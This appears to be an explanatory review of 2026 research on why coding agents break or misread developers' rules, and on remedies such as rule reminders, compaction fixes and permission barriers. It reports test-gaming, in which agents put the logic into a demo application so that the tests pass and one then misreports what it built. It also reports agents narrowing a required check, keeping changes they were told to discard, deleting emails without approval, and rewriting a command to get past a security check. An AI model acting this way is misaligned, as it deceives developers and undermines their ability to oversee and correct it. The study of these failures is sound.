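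Claude Code usually sided with the file, but on two subjects, configuration and the storage of money, it did so less than half the time. Storing money inconsistently can produce wrong amounts, a more serious problem than the mostly cosmetic effect of printing messages inconsistently. This difference in consequences may have affected the model's choices, but the experiment didn't test that.

Xu and Wu attribute the overall pattern to the file reaching the model as an instruction and the code reaching it as tool output. Their results fit this explanation but would also fit others. The extra sentence tells the agent exactly what to do, so it could work whatever caused the original behaviour. It also combines an order of precedence with a request for a report, so the experiment doesn't show whether the request alone would have stopped Codex from rewriting working modules.

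The rank of tool output isn't completely fixed either. OpenAI says an October 2025 clarification lets models treat relevant tool output as implicitly authoritative when doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Several modules that all use the same convention might reasonably qualify. GPT-6 Sol still followed the file in 93.9% of its choices.

### Ten requests to improve clean code

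The outdated rule resembles a slip, since nobody on the team still wants what it requires. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to a bad decision, in which a simulated developer repeatedly asked for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) when there was little left to improve.

The test programs were 50 short Java solutions to standard algorithm problems, between 13 and 229 lines long, and ten highly graded student projects of 1,395 to 2,065 lines each. Two Claude models in Claude Code and three GPT models in Codex each worked on every program. The simulated developer asked for refactoring ten times in one continuous session and never named a file, a target or a reason. The agents left the code unchanged in 454 of the 3,000 turns, or about 15%.

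The first round of edits seems to have been useful. Measures of complexity and of likely maintenance problems improved sharply after the first turn, which suggests that the programs weren't quite as clean as the researchers intended. After that, the measures levelled off, but the agents went on editing and the classes became more dependent on one another.

The next table covers the 50 short programs. Its middle column shows the total number of lines an agent added, deleted or modified before the first turn in which it changed nothing, divided by the program's original length. If an agent made changes in every turn, the total covers all ten turns.

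| Model | Lines changed before first stop | Turns with stop language that also contained edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 × original length | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4 × | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5 × | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.5 × | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 × | 16.0% |

The multiples are so large partly because the programs are tiny. Splitting a 20-line solution into several documented methods can easily triple its length. On the student projects, the corresponding figures ranged from 0.47 to 0.88.

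Claude Opus 4.8 was the first to stop on the short programs, after 3.24 turns on average, but when the requests continued, it changed a further 6.7 times the original length. In total, it changed about 16 times the original length, compared with about 10 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though GPT-5.5 rarely declined a request.

Much of this work had little lasting value. GPT-5.4 created and later removed an average of 13 classes or methods per short program. Claude Opus 4.8 added 42 and deleted about seven.

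### How often did agents edit after saying they were finished?

Jiang and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.8 used stop language on the student projects, it edited the code in the same turn 71.7% of the time. They interpret this as a model acting against its own judgement, but their method can't fully support that interpretation.

The researchers identified stop language with a keyword search for refusals, claims that the code was already as good as it should be, and requests that the developer name a concrete goal. Asking for a goal doesn't imply that the work is finished, so an agent that made an edit and then asked for one could match the search without contradicting itself. The search also covered the model's reasoning, so some matches may come from text not addressed to the developer.

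The accuracy figures for the search reveal a further problem. It flagged 430 of the 454 unchanged turns, with a precision of 0.72 (72% of the turns it flagged were unchanged). That implies about 430 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 597 flagged turns, of which about 167 contained edits. The researchers count those 167 turns as mistakes when they assess the search, but as contradictions when they assess the agents. Some are probably real contradictions and others false matches, but these figures don't show how many of each there are.

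By the same calculation, 28% of flagged turns across all five models contain edits, far less than the 71.7%. The higher figure comes from one model on ten programs, with at most 100 turns in total.

The broader finding that agents rarely refuse a pointless request and often give in after refusing doesn't depend on the keyword search. It is less clear whether giving in is a fault. Jiang and colleagues call it over-compliance and describe their simulated developer as "semi-adversarial". But someone who asks for more refactoring after hearing that the code is fine has given new evidence that they want it. OpenAI recommends that a model push back and then respect the user's decision, so an agent that objected once and then made a modest edit would be roughly following that guidance.

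Rewriting a program several times without objecting is harder to justify. A developer who keeps typing "refactor this further" presumably believes each round improves the code, and the agent is better placed to know that it doesn't.

The researchers also tried giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason, which didn't reduce the editing on the one program they tested. When a simulated expert gave concrete directions, the agent made even more edits before it first stopped, but this isn't evidence of excess because carrying out concrete directions is ordinary compliance. The agent wasn't told in any of these variations that it could leave the code alone. A developer who wants an honest answer could try, "If nothing is worth changing, say so and don't edit."

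### When a test displaces the request

Sometimes the instruction and the wish agree, but the agent works towards something else. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table, a web page component that displays rows and columns, moving it from the web framework React to another framework, Angular. The written task called for a reusable library, so that other programmers could put the table into their own applications, and it explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos".

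The researchers had 222 automatic tests that checked how the table behaved on screen. The tests needed a running page, so the researchers used a small demo application that was supposed to display the library. An agent could program the sorting directly into the demo, and the tests would pass even if the library couldn't sort anything.

GitHub's Copilot command-line agent did the work, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, under three conditions:

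- the agent had no access to the tests;
- the agent could run the tests, and its prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal";
- the agent could run the tests, but the prompt omitted that warning and some other guidance.

Agents that ran the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The study had 18 runs, three for each combination of model and condition.

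The researchers couldn't detect the shortcut from a passing score, so they also audited the finished code. For each of four features (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation), they checked whether the demo used the library or its own code. They then confirmed the result by disabling the library's version and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the demo didn't rely on the library's resizing code. In a Claude run, the same change caused 12 of the 29 to fail.

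| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

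Without the tests, every agent built a real library, but each library lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, nearly every run scored almost perfectly, but in seven of the twelve runs the demo did at least some of the work that belonged in the library. The lowest score in the GPT-5.5 row with a warning was 161, from an agent that never ran the tests and built a real library.

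The most extreme case was a GPT-5.5 run that put everything into one file of 1,758 lines and produced no library. Its final message still described standalone table components and reported that the tests had passed. A developer who relied on the message and the score would have found the problem only when trying to use the table elsewhere.

Ma and colleagues conclude in their paper's subtitle that coding agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". That is too strong for Claude Opus 4.7 with the warning, which delivered a working library and a perfect score in all three runs. Even then, the visible tests seem to have narrowed what the agent produced. All three Claude runs without the visible tests included the agent's own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package, while none of the six Claude runs with the visible tests included either.

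Three runs per cell are too few to establish how often this happens. They also can't show that the warning protected Claude, because the prompt without it left out other guidance too. The audit and the disabling of library code are much stronger evidence that the shortcut occurred where the researchers say it did.

The task said plainly that the developer wanted a library, and a strictly literal agent would have built one, so the agents didn't fail here by reading their instructions too literally. A developer who gives an agent a test suite can guard against the shortcut by adding a check for the property the tests miss. For example, the check could have a second, empty application import the library and sort a table.

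### Should agents simply do as they're told?

The main argument for literal obedience is that a developer can predict and correct it. If an agent follows instructions literally, the developer can trace a bad result to a particular sentence and change that sentence to get a different result. In the experiment with outdated files, one added sentence moved the agents' choices by 87 percentage points. An agent that acts on its own idea of the developer's wishes is harder to correct, because the developer first has to work out what it assumed.

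Reading instructions literally also makes prohibitions more reliable. "Do not touch the tests" is of little use if the agent may make an exception whenever it thinks the developer would allow one. Some developers therefore want agents to simply obey commands and to give advice only when asked.

Agents can also misjudge intent, as when Kimi K3 mistook a question for an invitation to edit. Giving agents more freedom to interpret instructions would make such errors more common unless their interpretations also improved.

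The case against literal obedience is that an agent carries out mistaken instructions as faithfully as good ones, and does so quickly. A developer can spot an unwanted style choice in the list of changes and reverse it, but can't restore a deleted backup that way. Literal obedience also requires developers to keep every standing rule accurate, and the survey of company repositories suggests that most of them never revisit the file that contains the rules.

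When a developer keeps asking for refactorings, an agent that always does as it's told won't warn them that the tenth is a waste of money. Inexperienced developers need that warning most and are the least likely to ask for it.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the agent can question an instruction but not overrule it. It can follow a doubtful instruction and mention the doubt if the result is easy to reverse, and ask first if the result would be permanent. Claude Code came close to this with the outdated files, but it raised the conflict only in its final reply, after it had written the code. If it had done so before starting, a developer who was present could have settled the matter with a one-word answer.

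The worst case is when an agent reinterprets an instruction without saying so. If a developer asks it to delete the backups "from the last 30 days" and it silently deletes the older ones instead, it may well have guessed right. But the developer won't learn that the instruction was wrong, and may give it again to an agent that takes it literally.

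## Why do agents break rules they have read, and what helps?

Agents sometimes break a rule that is clear, correct and in the model's input. The study of 20,574 sessions usually couldn't identify the cause, but other research suggests specific ones. These call for different remedies, so rewriting the rule in capital letters after every lapse may not address the actual problem.

### Training rewards what tests can check

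Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task several times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Tests are convenient for scoring because a computer can run them thousands of times without a person judging the results. It is harder to score whether an agent followed an instruction like "Ask me before you install anything", because somebody has to decide whether a message counted as asking.

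Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one company's approach to this problem. Cursor built Composer 2, a coding model, on the open model Kimi K2.5 and trained it in a close copy of the harness its customers use. The training rewarded code that was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Cursor also rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalized habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

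During training, Cursor's model started leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor monitors training for habits like these and occasionally adds a behaviour reward to counter them. So training can change how an agent works in ways its designers didn't intend, and they can correct only the changes they notice.

One part of the reward might even discourage some rules. Cursor applies a penalty that grows with x, a weighted total of the text the model generates, the tool output it receives, its tool calls and its turns:

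penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the curve, which flattens as x grows, so an extra step adds more to the penalty on a short job than on a long one. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, raising x from 3 to 4 adds 0.47 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 100 adds 0.10. Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy requests and to think longer about hard ones. But a rule such as "run the linter after every edit" adds steps, so following it lowers the reward unless another part of the reward makes up for it. The report doesn't show whether the penalty made Composer 2 worse at following such rules.

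Cursor uses an internal test to measure how well the model follows system prompts, user prompts, rules and skills. An "eager editing" test uses questions that the model should answer without changing code. The report gives scores for programming tasks but not for these two tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra rewards worked.

The obvious remedy is to make following rules count towards the reward in training. This is easiest for a ban on breaking things that already work. In the training tasks of *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the specification states what must not change, and the tests that check this already pass before the agent starts. The agent earns partial credit for the requirements it meets, but breaking anything that used to work (a regression) reduces the whole reward to zero, even if the agent meets every requirement.

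That method can't score rules about how the agent should work. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalizing the model when it breaks standard procedure, such as by placing a tool call inside its reasoning, where the harness may not be able to run it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a second model to read the agent's work and score how closely the agent followed a prescribed workflow, including steps such as running the tests.

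Both methods reward a routine that the trainers chose. Developers' rules vary by project, so a model has to learn to follow whatever rules the context file contains, and training on one routine may not teach that. Model judges can also be unreliable, as in Harness-IF, and training with such a judge could teach a model to earn high scores from it instead of following the rule.

Changes to harness prompts hint that training is helping. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found that the prompts for Codex's newest models no longer contain warnings against unrequested extras or a rule about commits. It interprets this as a sign that the models have internalised those norms. However, a maker can also drop a rule because it no longer wants agents to follow it. Mistral's harness, Vibe, for example, replaced a ban on commits with an instruction to make them.

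### The pull of earlier turns

A language model continues the text it receives, and in a long session much of that text is its own earlier work. If that work breaks a rule, the model receives both the rule and an example of breaking it.

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested whether models follow an instruction or imitate earlier replies in the conversation that contradict it. The researchers gave thirteen models an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 made-up replies in which the assistant had answered "EU", and asked a new question. Some instructions required a fixed phrase like this one, while others required answers that varied with the question, such as translating each question into Russian when the made-up replies had translated into French.

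The table shows how often seven of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths. The last column gives the number of contrary replies at which compliance on the varied tasks first fell to 50% or less.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Varied answers | Contrary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% | 16 |
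| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% | 11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% | 2 |

The thirteen models averaged 27% for fixed phrases and 43% for varied answers. The varied tasks are closer to coding, and in two of them the instruction was to write JavaScript after a run of Python answers, or the reverse.

The variety of the answers seems to matter more than whether the model has to think about the question. In follow-up tests on three models, a task that required reading each question but answering with one word had results similar to those for fixed phrases. When the task was to ignore the question and write a few sentences on a set topic, models did at least as well as on the other varied tasks. A coding agent's edits differ from turn to turn, which should help it resist. But some of its commands are nearly identical each time, and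 a forbidden command that it has already run five times may be harder to resist.

Turning on reasoning helped a lot in the two models tested. On the varied tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 70B from 4% to 60%. But Hermes-4 sometimes still failed with reasoning on. It once concluded that it should answer "USA", then answered "EU". In another run, after 43 French replies to a request for Russian, it decided that the user must have wanted French. That kind of inference can be plausible, since a developer who bans code comments and then accepts forty commented edits without objecting may have stopped caring.

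The experiment is artificial, as Camassa and Shiller acknowledge. A real agent's history contains no violations until it first breaks the rule, so this effect can't explain a first violation. It could explain why violations recur after a correction, as when Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly broke a monitoring rule that it had written for itself. If so, starting a new session might help more than another reminder, because it removes the earlier violations from the model's input, though the experiment didn't test this.

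It did provide some evidence about training by comparing three versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. The version trained only on example answers followed 4% of instructions on the varied tasks. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed 22%. A final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards left the figure at 22%, so in this model that stage neither strengthened nor weakened resistance to a contrary pattern.

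### Rules that the summary leaves out

In long sessions, a rule may disappear when the harness compacts the conversation into a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured this loss in 44 real sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and about 81% survived it. If each compaction kept 81% of the remaining constraints, fewer than half would be left after four compactions.

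Compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what not to do roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. Losing these instructions is worse, because an agent can recover a forgotten specification from the code it has already written, but it can't learn from that code that the developer said "don't commit without asking".

The same paper examined a benchmark that gives agents three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary already dropped about one of the three, even though its prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Asking the summariser to preserve constraints is therefore a weak remedy.

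*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. After the harness compacts the conversation, the user tells the agent to continue the task, and it deletes ten emails without approval. The paper proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary.

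Another approach, used in *CliffCompaction* (2026), is to keep the user's directives word for word for two compaction windows and then discard them. This prevents a summary from turning "this library only" into "the user approved new dependencies". But a ban typed at the start of a long session would eventually be lost unless the harness also supplied it from somewhere else.

A context file can be that other source. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another study of source code, found that Codex puts its initial context back into the prompt after compacting the conversation. Codex normally inserts the context file before the task, so a rule in that file should be more likely to survive compaction than one typed in the chat.

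Composer 2 writes its own summaries, and Cursor trains it to do so using the final reward for the task. Cursor reports that these summaries led to fewer errors than prompt-controlled compaction. But the training discourages dropping a rule from a summary only if breaking that rule lowers the reward, so summaries may still omit rules the reward doesn't cover.

### Repeating a rule when it applies

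A rule can still be in the context but have little effect because the agent received it hundreds of tool calls earlier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ZORO, a tool that brings each rule back when it becomes relevant. After the agent writes a plan, a language model attaches the applicable rules to each step. The agent must submit evidence that it followed a step's strict rules before it can mark the step as complete. If it tries to move on without that evidence, it gets an error that names the missing rule.

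The researchers ran nine substantial programming tasks under four conditions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a harness called Cline. Two software engineers scored every session from the code and the chat history.

| Condition | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% | 64% |
| Agent also marks steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules also attached to the steps | 68% | 61% |
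| Agent also proves each rule | 80% | 77% |

The differences in completed features could be due to chance. Rule-following rises by 29 percentage points from the first row to the last. Attaching rules to steps accounts for 13 of those points, and demanding proof accounts for another 12.

The tool helped most with rules about how to work, such as asking before a destructive action. Compliance with these rose from 35% to 87%, while compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. An agent can pick up a naming convention from the surrounding files, but it can't learn from them to ask first.

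The evidence comes from only 36 sessions, one per task and condition, in two projects that the researchers built themselves. The full system also used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), which may be worthwhile for a database migration but not for changing a button's colour. In the sessions with proof, many of the remaining failures came from ambiguities and loopholes in the rules, where an agent followed a rule's wording but not its purpose.

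*AgentGuard* (2026) uses a simpler kind of reminder, loading detailed guidance just before the agent takes a particular kind of action. For example, an agent considering changing a failing test receives a rule that allows the change only if the user asked for the test to be corrected. The guidance adds text to the model's context but doesn't block anything. Choosing the relevant rules may not be enough by itself, since it didn't improve compliance in TellOnce. A separate checker did, which is consistent with the gain from proof in ZORO.

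### When a rule conflicts with what the model has learned to value

How often a model follows an instruction can depend on whether the instruction agrees with its training. In the experiment with contrary replies, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to repeat a fixed phrase that agreed with its training, such as "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6% of instructions to repeat the opposite.

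In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in coding agents. They put a rule in an AGENTS.md file and gave the agent twelve coding requests in random order. Each rule favoured one value over another: usefulness of data over privacy, convenience over security, or speed over security. Other runs reversed the rule. In half of the experiments, the code also contained comments opposing the rule, in tones ranging from a colleague's suggestion to an official compliance warning.

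GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each did ten runs of every experiment. One rule required agents to pass on user records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini almost always broke this rule when the code contained contrary comments, but never without them. It also gradually abandoned a rule that favoured speed over repeated login checks, and by the ninth request it broke that rule in every run. Haiku rarely broke a rule without pressure, but under pressure it drifted towards privacy and security in two of the three pairs.

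Pressure in the opposite direction had much less effect on these two models, which suggests that they weren't just obeying whatever they had read last. Grok, however, sometimes stopped anonymising personal data when comments urged it to.

The asymmetry may come partly from how persuasive the comments were, and not only from the models' values. A warning about a legal violation is a stronger reason to change course than a complaint about slow code. Some agents may also have simply failed to carry out the instruction, because a second check for deliberate violations didn't confirm those that occurred without pressure under the rule favouring convenience.

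The drift is not always bad. Many developers would want an agent to pause if it found a warning that their instruction was illegal. But anyone who can add a comment to the project could write such a warning, and an agent that acts on it without telling the developer lets the comment's author overrule them.

The experiment suggests that two common precautions, checking an agent's first few requests and giving a reason for the rule, are inadequate. An agent that follows a rule at first may stop by the ninth request, and the rule about user records already gave a reason, an authorised data agreement. Telling agents which source takes precedence changed their choices when a context file disagreed with the code, but that test mostly covered minor conventions, and privacy concerns may be harder to override.

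### When another instruction contradicts the rule

The contradiction can also come from the user. OpenAI's 2024 guidelines gave a developer's instructions, usually in the system prompt, precedence over a user's. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models from that period on simple contradictions, such as a system prompt requiring at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five.

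When given only one of the two instructions, the models followed it in 75% to 91% of cases. When the two conflicted, the models followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. They rarely pointed out the contradiction, and each tended strongly to follow certain kinds of instruction, whichever message contained them.

In the same study, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised compliance on short prompts from 47.0% to 63.8% for GPT-4o and from 20.3% to 32.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 10.1% to 11.8% for Qwen-7B. The emphasis helped some models but made none of them reliable. The test involved no coding and the models are old. The newer agents in OctoBench still differed in whether they followed the user or the system prompt.

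### When the permitted route is blocked

An agent may also break a rule because following it would stop the agent from finishing. In an experiment described on a research forum, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro had to add a check that would block a commit if any file in the project had type errors (mismatches between kinds of data), and then make a commit that passed. The project already had hundreds of these errors. In most runs the agent didn't fix them all, and its usual shortcut was to limit the check to the files in the new commit.

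The agent took the shortcut less often when the prompt said that a simple script or a senior engineer would inspect the check, and the engineer had the larger effect. Both warnings also repeated that the check had to cover every file, and that reminder may account for some of the effect. But the engineer's warning worked better with the same reminder, so the kind of inspection seems to have mattered too. The agent could apparently have followed the instruction more often than it did.

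Giving the agent a permitted way to fail, such as "If there are too many old errors to fix, stop and tell me," seems sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. In another task from the same research, the instructions told agents to discard their changes if they missed a performance target, and two models kept the changes anyway. Because these scenarios were designed to tempt the models, they don't show how common such shortcuts are in ordinary work.

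### Telling an agent and stopping it

All the remedies so far make compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose agents obey a written ban on deleting data in 99% of the sessions where it matters. Over 500 such sessions, a developer should expect about five deletions. A credential that can't delete data prevents them all, provided the agent has no other way to delete it.

Barriers are good at blocking definite actions and poor at expressing what the developer wants:

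| What the developer wants | A possible barrier | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tests | Read-only test files | The agent changes a setting so that a test no longer runs |
| No new library without approval | Confirmation for install commands | The agent copies the library's code into the project |
| No lost data | Credentials that can't delete | The agent overwrites good records with wrong ones |
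| A small change | A limit on lines per commit | The agent changes forty lines in the wrong place |
| Readable code | An automatic formatter | The agent chooses confusing names |

A barrier can also be too strict. In the parser.py example, one test lists the wrong date. If the test files are read-only, the agent can't correct that test even after the developer agrees that it should, so someone has to lift the restriction. A written rule can include an exception for edits the developer approves.

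*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* compared a rules file with an enforcement gate. The author fixed the design before running any agents and judged the results from records that the agents couldn't alter. The study tested security boundaries with three of its four agents. Those agents rarely tried to cross the boundaries, so neither the file nor the gate had much to prevent. Fifteen runs per boundary were also too few for a statistical verdict. Even an agent that never tried in fifteen runs could have a true attempt rate as high as 22%.

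The paper nevertheless recommends enforcing security in the agent's environment, with a gate in front of risky services, no credentials left lying around, and only the access the task needs. The experiment doesn't prove that this is better, but the reasoning is sound, because a gate works the same way however the agent interprets its instructions. The PocketOS deletion, which involved a token with excessive permissions, supports the same advice.

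Agents sometimes look for ways around barriers. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote a command to get past a malfunctioning security check. A useful barrier therefore includes instructions for what to do next. ZORO's error message gives the unproven rule and the command for proving it. A blocked deletion could return "Ask the developer to delete this" instead of just "permission denied".

### What supports the usual advice on wording and placement?

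Developers hear that a context file should be short and that instructions work best at the end of a prompt. In May 2026, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* reported that no controlled comparison had validated either recommendation by changing one feature at a time. One widely quoted limit, about 300 lines for CLAUDE.md, came from practitioners' advice.

There are still reasons to keep the file short. An agent is less likely to follow every rule as rules accumulate, and each rule takes up space. The same paper cites an ETH Zurich study in which context files tended to reduce success on programming tasks and raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. These results don't show that agents ignored the files, since obeying a rule to run extra checks would also raise the cost.

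The most direct evidence on placement favours putting a rule next to the step it governs, as in ZORO. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because attaching a rule to a step also repeats the rule and often changes the plan. A rule that must last through a long session belongs in a context file.

Advice on wording is harder to generalise. Some evidence from older models suggests that emphasis helps, while negative wording has no consistent effect. *Harness Engineering* found that OpenCode maintains nine prompts for different model families, some stricter than others. Another harness, Hermes, adds enforcement text only for certain families, and comments in its source code cite failures its developers had observed. Because these harnesses vary their wording by model family, a developer who switches models should check that the old rules still work.

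Developers can also revise a rule after seeing how an agent applies it. In the user study of ZORO, twelve experienced programmers each completed two tasks, adding notes wherever they disliked how the agent had applied a rule. They rewrote 13 rules that the agent had not applied correctly in the first task and used them again in the second, where the agent applied 12 correctly. Some of those 12 might have been applied correctly without rewriting, because the tasks were different and no group kept the original wording.
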